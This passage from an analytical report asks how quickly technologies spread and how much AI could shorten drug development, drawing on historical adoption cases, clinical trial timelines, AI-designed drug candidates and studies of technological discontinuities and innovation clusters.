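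Companies are trying to edit stem cells inside the body, which could remove the need for a cell factory and chemotherapy. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug made for his mutation, about six months after they began designing it. Scientists can make a treatment for one patient that quickly, but each further mutation may need its own design and safety tests.

### Why self-copying is not enough

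Unlike machines, crops, moulds and live vaccines can copy themselves, sometimes very quickly, but their use can spread much more slowly than the copying allows. India imported enough seed of the new wheat to plant about 180,000 hectares at 100 kilograms a hectare, or between 1% and 2% of its wheat land. If each hectare had yielded three tonnes and farmers had kept the whole harvest for seed, they could have planted about 40% of the country's wheat land the next season and all of it the season after. In practice, the new wheat took four or five years to cover a third. Farmers ate or sold much of the grain, and many lacked the water and fertiliser to make the switch worthwhile.

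The offspring of hybrid corn lose much of its vigour, so farmers have to buy new seed every year. Seed companies expanded to meet the demand. In one Iowa district, the number of producers who entered hybrids in the official yield test rose from 5 in 1935 to 50 in 1941. Griliches found that the supply of seed rarely held farmers back after the first few years. Breeding was the constraint, because each cycle of inbreeding takes a growing season and a new hybrid then has to be tested in local fields.

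In 1803 a Spanish expedition carried smallpox vaccine across the Atlantic in the bodies of 22 orphan boys. Doctors vaccinated the boys two at a time. The vaccine multiplied in each pair, and fluid from their sores was used to vaccinate the next, so it was still alive on arrival. It reached much of Spanish America and the Philippines within about two years. Although the vaccine could multiply without limit, smallpox persisted in Asia and Africa into the 1970s because vaccinators had not reached enough people. Golden Rice seed would multiply just as readily, but farmers in the Philippines are not allowed to plant it.

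### What separated fast cases from slow ones

The technologies that spread fastest fitted into work that people already did. An Iowa farmer could plant hybrid seed with the same machine in the same field, and a nurse could give a Covid vaccine in a few minutes. Treating a patient with Casgevy takes a specialised hospital team months, so it would not spread as fast even if its price fell sharply.

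The speed of adoption also depended on who paid. Iowa's farmers recovered the cost of hybrid seed at the next harvest. Most people with HIV in Africa could not have afforded the drugs themselves, and treatment spread there only after donors started paying for it. Governments bought most of the penicillin made during World War II and almost all of the Covid vaccines. GLP-1 drugs have spread quickly in the United States even though many users pay for them out of pocket, but few people elsewhere can afford American prices.

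All of the fast cases followed long preparation. Corn breeders had worked on hybrids for almost three decades before Iowa's farmers adopted them. Penicillin had been known for 15 years before mass production, which relied on an existing fermentation industry. The messenger RNA in Covid vaccines had 30 years of research behind it. The first polio vaccine was licensed only six years after scientists found a new way to grow the virus, the shortest of these gaps. But scientists had identified the virus in 1908, and two earlier vaccines had failed in trials in 1935, after which several children died.

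## How much could AI shorten the making and testing of new medicines?

A new medicine usually takes about 14 years from the first search for a drug to approval. AI has already sped up the early work of choosing a biological target and designing a molecule. But trials in people and the regulator's review take about ten of those years, and much of that time is spent finding patients and waiting to see how the drug affects them.

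### The stages of drug development

Scientists start with a target, usually a protein that helps cause the disease. Chemists then make and test molecules that act on it until one looks good enough to be a candidate drug. Laboratories check its safety in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials then test its safety in people, usually 20 to 100. In Phase 2, researchers give it to up to several hundred patients and look for signs that it works. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. If the results are good, the company applies for approval.

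| Stage | Usual length | Share that succeed | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and candidate molecule | 3–4 years | – | Thinking and laboratory work |
| Animal and other safety tests | About 1 year | – | Laboratory work |
| Phase 1 | Several months | 64% | Enrolling volunteers, watching for side effects |
| Phase 2 | Several months to 2 years | 32% | Enrolling patients, watching the disease |
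| Phase 3 | 1–4 years | 60% | Enrolling more patients, watching for longer |
| Regulator's review | About 1 year | 83% | Reading and checking |

The three phase lengths are the FDA's guide figures, as reproduced in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The first row's estimate comes from Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*. The success rates are for drugs in trials between 2003 and 2011. Together, they give a drug entering Phase 1 about a 10% chance of approval. Other estimates differ, partly because they count differently. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) counts each pairing of a drug with a disease separately, and puts the chance at 6.7% for 2014 to 2023, down from 7.9% three years earlier. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* gives about 12%.

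Trials take longer in practice than the FDA's ranges suggest. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) reports that clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025. The median was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), so AI has not yet made the whole process faster. Half of trials needed more than 16 months to enrol their patients (IQVIA, *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth*, 2026), and the idle gaps between trials grew by three months in 2025 (IQVIA Institute, *Global R&D Trends 2026*).

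AI can speed up the thinking, and robots can take over some of the laboratory work, but cells and animals still need time to respond. Animal results are also a poor guide to what will work in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review of treatments for acute injuries, found that only 20% of 1,257 rodent studies led to human trials of a treatment for the same or a related condition. Of 83 drugs whose outcomes the reviewers could classify, three became new medicines, without major caveats, for the injury that scientists had tested them on. An AI model trained on such experiments may be better at predicting which treatments work in rodents than which work in people.

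Past advances in the laboratory are also a reason for caution, because they made one stage of drug development much cheaper without making the whole process cheaper. Since 1950 chemists have gained automated screening, gene sequencing and computer models of proteins. Over the same period, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation, fell about 80-fold, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. The new tools may still have helped, since regulators now ask for more evidence than they did in 1950 and new drugs have to improve on older ones.

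### The earliest approval for a project begun in January 2027

Suppose AI removes the design stage, and enrolment and review take half as long as they do now. Enrolment for three trials, at the median of 16 months each, now takes four years. Review takes about another year, leaving five of the ten clinical years for treatment, follow-up, analysis and the gaps between trials.

| Stage | Now | With the changes |
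|---|---|---|
| Target and candidate molecule | 3.5 years | 0 |
| Animal and other safety tests | 1 year | 1 year |
| Enrolment in three trials | 4 years | 2 years |
| Treatment, follow-up, analysis and gaps | 5 years | 5 years |
| Review | 1 year | 6 months |
| Total | 14.5 years | 8.5 years |
| Approval if work begins in January 2027 | Mid-2041 | Mid-2035 |

The changes would save six years, but the drug would still not be approved until mid-2035. The split is rough, because medians for separate stages can't strictly be added together and Phase 1 trials often enrol faster than later ones. AI might also plan each trial while the previous one is running. If the gaps between trials account for two of the five years, removing them would bring approval forward to mid-2033.

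These dates are for a typical drug, and the fastest drugs take much less time. At the bottom of the FDA's ranges, Phases 1 and 2 take six months each and Phase 3 takes a year. With a year of animal tests first and no gaps, Phase 3 would end in January 2030. The FDA's faster "priority" review takes about eight months. If that were halved, approval would come around May 2030. This is about the earliest defensible date without an emergency, and it requires a disease with plenty of willing patients, a drug that works within weeks, and no failed or repeated trial.

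Raising the success rate would lead to more approvals but would hardly change the date of the first one, because each successful drug would still go through the same trials. Suppose 100 candidates enter Phase 1 in January 2028. At the success rates in the first table, about 10 of them would win approval. If AI doubled the Phase 2 rate from 32% to 64%, about 20 would. If approval dates averaged mid-2035 with a standard deviation of 18 months, the first of 10 approvals would come in early 2033 on average, and the first of 20 about six months earlier. At the original success rates, ten times as many candidates would bring the first approval forward to late 2031, but only if doctors could find ten times as many patients for the trials.

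The success rate matters more to people with a particular disease. If companies try one drug at a time against it and each failure takes five years, raising each drug's chance of success from one in ten to one in five halves the expected number of attempts. For a disease with a long record of failures, such as Alzheimer's, that could bring a good treatment decades sooner.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

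No regulator has yet tested these hopes with a full approval. As of October 2026 the FDA had fully approved no drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The leading candidates and the best-known failures are:

| Drug and developer | Disease | What AI did | Stage in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus, then Takeda) | Psoriasis | Helped choose a molecule for a known target | FDA decision due in early 2027 |
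| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Lung scarring | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3, results expected in October 2029 |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody against a known target | Phase 3, results expected in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Matched an existing compound to the disease | Stopped in 2025, after Phase 2 |
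| BEN-2293 (BenevolentAI) | Eczema | Chose the target | Failed in Phase 2 in 2023 |
| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Identified the candidate | Failed in an early trial |

Most other AI-derived drugs are at an earlier stage. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, cites a count of 75 such drugs that had entered trials since 2015. In 2023, 67 of them were still in trials, mostly in Phases 1 and 2.

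#### Success rates so far

AI-discovered drugs have passed Phase 1 unusually often. The same cancer review gives a Phase 1 success rate approaching 90%, against 40% to 65% historically, but a Phase 2 rate of about 40%, which is no better than average. *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (Roland, 2026), a newer comparison of small companies only, reports a 75% Phase 1 success rate for programmes with verified use of AI, well above that of similar companies without it. In Phase 2 the two groups did about equally well, and too few AI programmes had finished Phase 3 to compare.

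If AI raises the Phase 1 success rate to 90% and changes nothing else, a drug's overall chance of approval goes from about 10% to about 14%. If the Phase 1 success rate rises only to 75%, the overall chance would be 12%. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and most drugs that pass it fail later because they don't work well enough.

Critics also doubt that AI deserves the credit for the good results in Phase 1. The cancer review cites Bender and colleagues, who argue that most AI programmes stick to well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are rarer anyway. Choosing easier projects would produce the same pattern of good results in Phase 1 and ordinary ones in Phase 2. But Roland points out that if AI were only helping weak drugs pass Phase 1, more of them than usual should fail in Phase 2, and they don't.

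PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of drugs from AI-based companies advance from Phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry, which suggests a real gain. The article warns that the data are limited, and the AI companies are young and work on a different mix of diseases from the wider industry, so this figure is weaker evidence than Roland's.

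#### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the best test of whether AI can invent a medicine, because software chose the target as well as the molecule. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue slowly fills the lungs. The discovery paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that the team took roughly 18 months to get from the target, a protein called TNIK, to a candidate drug. Singh estimates that traditional methods would have taken three to four years. So AI may have saved about two years on a project that takes well over a decade.

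After a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people, doctors in China tested the drug on 71 patients. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the trial randomly assigned patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, on top of their usual treatment. Its main purpose was to check safety. A few patients had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium.

The encouraging result was in lung capacity, which doctors measure as the volume of air a patient can force out in one breath. Patients on the highest dose gained 98.4 millilitres on average, while those on placebo lost 20.3. With only about 18 people in each group, both numbers are very uncertain. AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* gives a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 for placebo. Combining these gives a difference of about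 119 millilitres, with an interval of roughly −11 to 248. That interval just includes zero, so the apparent benefit may be due to chance. The investigators called the quality-of-life data "largely inconclusive" and asked for longer and larger trials.

The rival drug bexotegrast shows why larger trials are needed. It also slowed the loss of lung capacity in a 12-week Phase 2 trial, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Its developer stopped a larger trial in 2025 after a safety board found more disease-related problems among patients on the drug than among those on placebo.

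The first patient in rentosertib's Phase 3 trial received a dose in September 2026. The trial is to enrol about 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat each for a year. The main results are due in October 2029, according to the official registry, 37 months after the first dose. If AI helped doctors enrol patients in half the time, the results might come about a year sooner. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 if all goes well, or between late 2029 and late 2030. Rentosertib, the drug that best represents AI's early promise, could therefore just reach patients by the end of 2030, after a search that began around 2019.

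#### Zasocitinib and GB-0895

Zasocitinib has much stronger results. Takeda reports two Phase 3 trials with about 1,800 psoriasis patients in total. After 16 weeks, 71% of patients on the drug in one trial and 69% in the other had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% and 13% on placebo and about 31% on apremilast, an older pill. These are the company's own figures, which the FDA is now reviewing, but the trials were large, randomized and blinded, and a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. In a later trial, zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill with the same target. More than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*.

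The trials show that zasocitinib works, but they are weaker evidence of what AI contributed. Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Its head of research told the trade publication PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". An earlier drug, Sotyktu, had already shown that the target was a good one. Johnson & Johnson's new psoriasis pill, Icotyde, is not marketed as an AI drug, but it completely cleared the skin of up to 32% of patients, compared with 25% to 33% for zasocitinib in its first two trials, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026).

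Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so even with a quick design, a known target and excellent results, the drug will have taken about seven years to reach an FDA decision. At the same pace, a compound that AI designed in January 2027 would get its decision around the end of 2033.

GB-0895 is an antibody for severe asthma that patients would receive as a shot every six months. Generate Biomedicines says AI "optimized" it. The drug's two Phase 3 trials each need 786 people. The first participant received a dose in January 2026, and the company expects to finish enrolment in the first half of 2028, so recruitment alone would take more than two years.

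None of these three drugs would reach transformative scale even if every patient took it, because psoriasis, lung scarring and asthma each cause less than 1% of the world's deaths.

#### Failures

The failures of AI-discovered drugs look much like those of other drugs. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, describes Verge's ALS candidate, which never got past an early trial. After a year, Recursion's REC-994 seemed to be shrinking brain lesions in patients on the higher dose. Longer follow-up, which a shorter development programme would have left out, didn't confirm the trend, and the company dropped the drug.

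Most medicines that could arrive by 2030 are already in late trials. Based on that pipeline and past success rates, the IQVIA Institute expects companies to launch 70 to 80 new active substances a year over the next five years, about the same as the 79 they launched in 2025. If AI adds many better candidates to the pipeline in 2027, few of them will launch within those five years.

### Shortening trials without new science

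Trials can be much faster than they usually are, and some of the quickest ways to speed them up have little to do with AI.

Doctors can measure a surrogate endpoint, which changes early and stands in for what patients care about, such as living longer. Examples are the amount of HIV in the blood and the size of a tumour. Since 1992 the FDA has approved drugs for serious diseases based on surrogates that it considers reasonably likely to predict a benefit. This can save years, but only if the surrogate is a good one. In September 2026 Novartis announced that pelacarsen, which lowers a cholesterol-carrying particle called lipoprotein(a), had not reduced heart attacks and strokes in a late-stage trial. Many cardiologists had expected it to. If regulators had accepted the blood test as sufficient evidence, they would have approved a drug without the benefit they expected.

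A platform trial compares several treatments with one shared control group, and researchers can add or drop treatments as results come in. The best-known example is RECOVERY, which Oxford researchers set up in British hospitals at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020. By mid-June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators from about 41% to 29%, and doctors adopted it almost at once. Staff filled in very short forms, so thousands of patients could join. Conditions were also ideal, because hospitals were full of patients with the same disease, the trial only had to count deaths within 28 days, and doctors had used dexamethasone since the 1950s. An AI-designed molecule would have no such safety record, so it would have to go through Phase 1 first.

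Companies can also overlap the phases. Merck first gave its cancer drug pembrolizumab (Keytruda) to a patient in early 2011 and kept adding patients to the same Phase 1 trial until it had more than 1,200. The drug shrank tumours so clearly that the FDA approved it in September 2014, three and a half years after the first dose. A candidate that entered trials in January 2028 and moved as fast as Keytruda would get approval in mid-2031.

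In an emergency, regulators accept less evidence. For Covid vaccines, the FDA asked for about two months of follow-up in half of the participants before authorising emergency use. High infection rates also sped up the trials. Pfizer's trial had about 44,000 participants and needed around 170 of them to catch Covid for a firm result, which took less than four months. With a tenth as many infections, it would have taken years. Trials for most diseases have to wait for the disease to progress, and few regulators would consider heart disease or dementia this kind of emergency.

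#### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

Drug regulators have made several changes that could save time. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to replace some animal tests of antibody drugs with computer models and human cells. In June it announced vouchers meant to give selected drugs a review of one to two months. After the Philadelphia baby's gene-editing treatment, the agency's leaders described a route to approval for drugs tailored to a few patients. In early 2026 they said they would normally require one large trial with supporting evidence instead of two. China shortened its review of applications to begin trials of some innovative drugs to 30 working days.

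The vouchers would cut the most time from the worked example, by shortening its review from six months to about two. Dropping the second large trial would mostly save money, because companies usually run the two at the same time, as Takeda and Generate Biomedicines did. But it would also free patients for other trials, and a shortage of patients is one reason enrolment is slow.

Regulators have moved more cautiously on AI itself. Singh describes draft FDA guidance from January 2025 that sets out seven steps for judging whether an AI model is credible enough to support a regulatory decision. The guidance doesn't cover AI used to discover drugs, so companies can use any AI they like at that stage. In December 2025 the FDA qualified its first AI tool for use in trials, a program that helps pathologists score liver biopsies. Around the end of September 2026, US health officials announced further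 measures to speed up trials, and one official told reporters that the measures could help open a path for predictive AI.

### Better drugs and simulated patients

Optimists think AI could make trials shorter by making drugs better. Many trials are large and slow because the drugs in them barely work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit at the usual statistical standard, a trial needs about this many patients in each group:

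n = 16 / d²

Here d is the average benefit divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients differ. A drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while one with d = 0.4 needs 100. Doubling the effect therefore cuts the size of the trial by three-quarters, and enrolment time by the same fraction if the recruitment rate is steady. This is a good argument, and Keytruda is an example of it.

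A trial needs fewer patients to show that a drug works if the benefit is large, but a large benefit doesn't make rare harms easier to detect. The gap between 70% on zasocitinib and 12% on placebo is so large that about ten patients in each group would have been enough to show that the drug beats a placebo. Takeda based its application on nearly 3,000 patients, which it needed partly to compare the drug with apremilast and partly to look for side effects. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, a trial has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. For drugs that people take for years, international guidelines recommend treating about 1,500 people in total, at least 100 of them for a year.

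Regulators might accept a smaller safety database for a drug that cures a deadly disease, as they already do for some cancer drugs. They are unlikely to do so for a pill that healthy people would take to prevent such a disease.

Simulation could also help with this problem. KSL reports on BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen company that simulates giving drugs to patients. In July 2026 it shared its predictions for several big trials with Reuters before the results came out, and it was right about five of the first six. It correctly expected a Novartis drug for a rare muscle disease to disappoint, although Novartis's chief executive had predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year. Its one mistake was predicting that pelacarsen would succeed. Coin tosses would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time, so the record is promising but far too short to rely on.

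Even a very good simulator would mainly help companies decide which trials to skip. That would save a lot of money, since the industry spends about $140 billion a year on human testing and most of the drugs fail. It would also raise the success rate and leave more patients available for trials of more promising drugs. A drug that works would still have to go through its trials unless regulators came to trust the simulator instead. They would first want to see it correctly predict the results of many real trials, which take years.

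### Long-term safety and ageing

Some harms appear only after long use. Merck launched the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The extra risk became clear only after about 18 months of treatment, so even a well-run one-year trial could have missed it. AI might have identified the danger from the drug's chemistry, and some scientists suspected it early, but suspicion alone didn't prove that the risk was real.

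Drugs against ageing are the hardest to test quickly. An adult's risk of death doubles roughly every eight years, so a drug that delayed ageing by one year would lower that risk by about 8%. Americans aged 70 have about a 2% chance of dying within a year, and a three-year trial would need around 70,000 of them to detect an 8% reduction. If a drug reversed eight years of ageing and halved the risk, about 1,500 people would be enough. The optimists are therefore right that a larger effect would be far easier to detect, but the trial would still last three years.

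A team of American researchers has proposed a more practical trial of metformin, an old diabetes drug. It would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years and count new cases of age-related diseases as well as deaths. Even if AI discovered a much better drug in January 2027, a trial of that length could not finish before 2033. Scientists are trying to develop blood tests that measure how fast someone is ageing, which could serve as surrogates and give an answer within months. But they can't be sure that a drug that improves the test results also lengthens life until they have followed people long enough to compare death rates.

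## How often do technologies jump ahead or arrive in clusters?

A cascade around 2030 would need several technologies to advance suddenly at about the same time. Large jumps in performance are rare, at roughly one per thousand years for a given measure, and most recorded jumps did not lead quickly to wide use. Inventions do cluster, but those in the best-known clusters came into wide use decades apart.

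### How AI Impacts counted jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years early an advance arrived relative to the earlier trend. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. A machine that takes it to 800 today makes 100 years' worth of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. Jumps of at least 100 years count as large. They count as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be well outside it, which is a matter of judgment.

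The researchers deliberately looked for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) describes how they gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a reward and searching for images of abrupt graphs. They studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, and 12 of the trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this share as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Ten events produced all of these jumps:

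| Year | Event | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* steamship | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
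| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Atomic bomb | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Highest working temperature | 140 |

No five-year period contains three of them, though a search of more trends would find more jumps and might find such a period.

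*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year. At that rate, a given trend has about a 0.4% chance of such a jump over four years. Some of the records go back thousands of years, which lowers the average, and nine of the ten events that produced these jumps happened after 1850. But even a rate ten times as high would give only a 4% chance over four years. Grace also finds no obvious increase in the rate of jumps since 1800.

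### A sample of 50 technologies

The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* examines 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, to try to avoid picking cases because they had jumped. Relying mostly on Wikipedia articles, it classifies 19 as having leapt ahead at some point, 13 as technologies that might have and 18 as ones that probably had not. It counts 12 of the jumps as big, or 24% of the sample, including those in printing, aluminium, aviation and radar.

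That share is lower than AI Impacts' 32%, but the post's yearly rate is ten times as high. The author measured how long technologies took to make their first big jump, counting from 1750 or from the technology's start if that came later. The average wait was 88 years, which implies roughly a 1% chance each year. This rate leaves out the 38 technologies without a big jump, while AI Impacts' average includes trends that never jumped. Across all 50 technologies, the chance of a big jump is about 0.24% a year, or 1% over four years.

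The two studies also define a jump differently. AI Impacts needs a series of numbers to calculate one, while the post's author accepted a general impression that a field had leapt ahead. The author guesses that a third of the 12 big jumps would meet AI Impacts' standard, which would be 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had investigated seven of the technologies with big jumps and confirmed three. At that rate, about five of the 12 would qualify, so the guess seems reasonable.

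By the stricter standard, about one technology in ten ever makes a large jump, and the yearly chance across all technologies is about 0.1%, the same as AI Impacts' figure. The match is partly luck, because AI Impacts' choice of cases raises its rate, while its ancient records lower it.

### Why a jump need not lead to fast spread

The atomic bomb made the largest jump in the table without clearly making explosions cheaper. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. The first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. But AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars, or about $111,000 including development. A ton of TNT cost about $10,400 in 1920. The comparison is rough, partly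 because the TNT figure covers only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because many people look for improvements and there are plenty of small ones to find. The main study offers some support for this. Its 16 measures of product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, while the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. Buyers usually care more about cost and overall usefulness than about any one feature, so jumps seem to be most common in the measures that least affect how fast technologies spread. However, the study has few measures of cost.

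Several of the other record-breakers were commercial failures or remained rare for decades. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message and failed after about a month. The second, eight years later, was a lasting success. John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew the Atlantic in 1919, but ships carried most transatlantic passengers until the late 1950s. The 1987 superconductor works at temperatures that cheap liquid nitrogen can reach, yet almost forty years later power grids hardly use it.

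A technology can also spread quickly without causing a jump. Penicillin spread quickly, but Grace found no jump of even ten years in US syphilis cases or deaths. The sharpest fall in deaths began slightly before most patients could have received penicillin. An earlier drug also already worked about as well, though it was much more unpleasant to take.

Some jumps come from steady progress that passes a threshold. The Wright brothers' first plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner six years later, but it could travel only hundreds of feet. By the time planes could cross an ocean, they had become about four times as fast as ships. Someone following both the speed and range of planes could have predicted the jump in how fast people could cross an ocean. Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles.

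Jumps may matter more as a sign of faster progress to come. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 discovery, for example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a jump in 2027 would be a reason to expect better prototypes by 2030, but better performance may not bring wide use, as with these superconductors.

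### Two famous clusters

Historians often point to two bursts of invention, one in the late nineteenth century that produced electric power, synthetic chemicals and new engines, and one around the Second World War that produced antibiotics, jets, nuclear power and computers. In the table, "wide use" means that a technology had reached roughly half of the homes, machines or market named, but the date for penicillin is a looser judgment.

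| Technology | First working version | Wide use | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Late nineteenth century** | | | |
| Telephone | 1876 | 1946, US homes | 70 |
| Synthetic indigo dye | 1880 | By 1914, world market | At most 34 |
| Electric power | 1882 | About 1920 in US factories, 1925 in US homes | 38 to 43 |
| Petrol car | 1885 | Mid-1920s, US families | About 40 |
| Diesel engine | 1897 | About 1952, US locomotives | 55 |
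| **Around the Second World War** | | | |
| Jet engine | 1937 | Mid-1960s, airline travel | About 28 |
| Penicillin | 1941, first patients | 1945, US | 4 |
| Nuclear reactor | 1942 | About 1983, French electricity | 41 |
| Electronic computer | 1945 | About 2000, US homes | 55 |

In the earlier cluster, the first working versions appeared within 21 years, but the technologies came into wide use over about forty years. In the later cluster, four working versions appeared within eight years, but wide use was spread over 55 years, from penicillin to the home computer. Most of these dates come from leading countries, so they make adoption look faster than it was worldwide.

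Among the cases here, the closest thing to a cascade came in the United States in the early 1920s, when cars, home electricity and electric motors in factories all passed the halfway mark within about five years. But home electricity and factory motors were uses of the same technology, and most of the world was far behind.

### Long waves

Some economists see such clusters as part of a regular pattern. The Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff argued in the 1920s that economies speed up and slow down in waves of about half a century. Joseph Schumpeter later explained these waves mainly by innovation. *Cycles in basic innovations* (de Groot and Franses, 2005) describes his view that entrepreneurs turn inventions into a new, fast-growing industry, then imitators crowd in, profits shrink and growth slows until the next burst of innovation. Gerhard Mensch added that companies take up radical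 ideas mainly in depressions, when their old products no longer make money. Other researchers found weaker clustering than he did, and placed it mostly in the recoveries after depressions.

The economist Carlota Perez describes surges of related technologies. In each surge, investors first fund new industries and infrastructure, and wider deployment follows once laws, firms and habits have adapted. You On AI Field Guide's *Technological Revolutions Framework* dates the start of her five surges to 1771 (the Industrial Revolution), 1829 (railways and steam power), 1875 (electricity and steel), 1908 (mass production and oil) and 1971 (information technology). The gaps between these dates average 50 years but range from 33 to 63. If AI began a sixth surge that followed this pattern, most of the deployment would come well after 2030.

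#### Statistical doubts

Random events bunch together too. If major innovations arrived independently at an average of one a year, about one five-year period in thirty would have ten or more, twice the usual number. Historians studying two centuries would probably find one such period and might look for its cause. The usual test compares the real dates with a Poisson process, a model in which events arrive independently. In that model the variance of the yearly counts equals their mean, so a larger variance suggests clustering.

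In *Breaking the waves* (2003), Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen ran tests of this kind on a combined list of basic innovations. They found more bunching than a Poisson process would produce, the weakest form of clustering they had defined. In *Long Waves* (2003), Silverberg explains that further tests found no regular period and no sign that one burst set off another. He also says that Schumpeter never claimed that unrelated innovations cluster every fifty years, though later writers often attributed the idea to him.

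De Groot and Franses reached a different result by fitting overlapping cycles to yearly counts of basic innovations from 1764 to 1976. They found periods of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. But the longest cycle would repeat only three and a half times in those 213 years, and a curve made from five cycles can fit many irregular patterns. They also acknowledge that the long economic wave is still mostly a pattern in prices. Silverberg and Verspagen's reading therefore seems safer.

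The lists are also open to dispute. Researchers have relied on experts to choose the major innovations, and it is often unclear which year to assign to each. Mensch used a list that its compilers had not meant to be representative and that focused more on inventions than on innovations.

In earlier work, Silverberg and Lehnert found that a burst of innovation had almost no connection with productivity growth at the time but predicted it well 20 to 30 years later. If this lag still held, a burst in 2027 would raise productivity growth from about 2047 at the earliest.

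### What linked the members of each cluster

Some technologies in the late nineteenth-century cluster relied on the same input, electricity from generators. The process that made aluminium cheap, invented in 1886, needs large electric currents, so it became practical only after engineers had built good generators. Cheap electricity later helped other chemical industries. But early telephones ran on batteries, and Rudolf Diesel's engine depended little on power stations.

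Links between famous projects can also look stronger in hindsight than they were. The *Great Eastern*, a record-breaking ship, helped to produce another record-breaker by laying the second Atlantic telegraph cable. But other ships had laid the first cable, and Grace doubts that the second needed such a huge ship.

Which technologies cluster together depends on the dates used. Karl Benz built his car three years after Edison's power station opened, yet Perez places electricity and mass-produced cars in surges that begin 33 years apart. Grouping technologies by when they became widely used, instead of when they were invented, would put the telephone with penicillin, because Americans adopted both widely in the mid-1940s.

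The 1940s cluster has the clearest common cause. Governments at war paid for penicillin factories, reactors, jet engines and early computers, and they accepted costs that private buyers would have refused. But the war mainly sped up work that had already begun. Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin's effect on bacteria in 1928, Frank Whittle ran a jet engine in 1937, and German chemists split uranium in 1938.

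After 1945, each technology faced different obstacles. Penicillin already had patients, doctors and a fermentation industry. Jet airliners needed longer-lasting engines and airframes, while nuclear power needed utilities willing to pay for very large plants. Computers remained too expensive for most homes until engineers could put thousands of transistors on a chip. Like the war, AI could advance several technologies at once, but it could also keep helping engineers with these later problems. To produce a cascade, it would have to shorten the longest of these delays as well as the time needed for invention.

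## How fast could robots and automated factories multiply?

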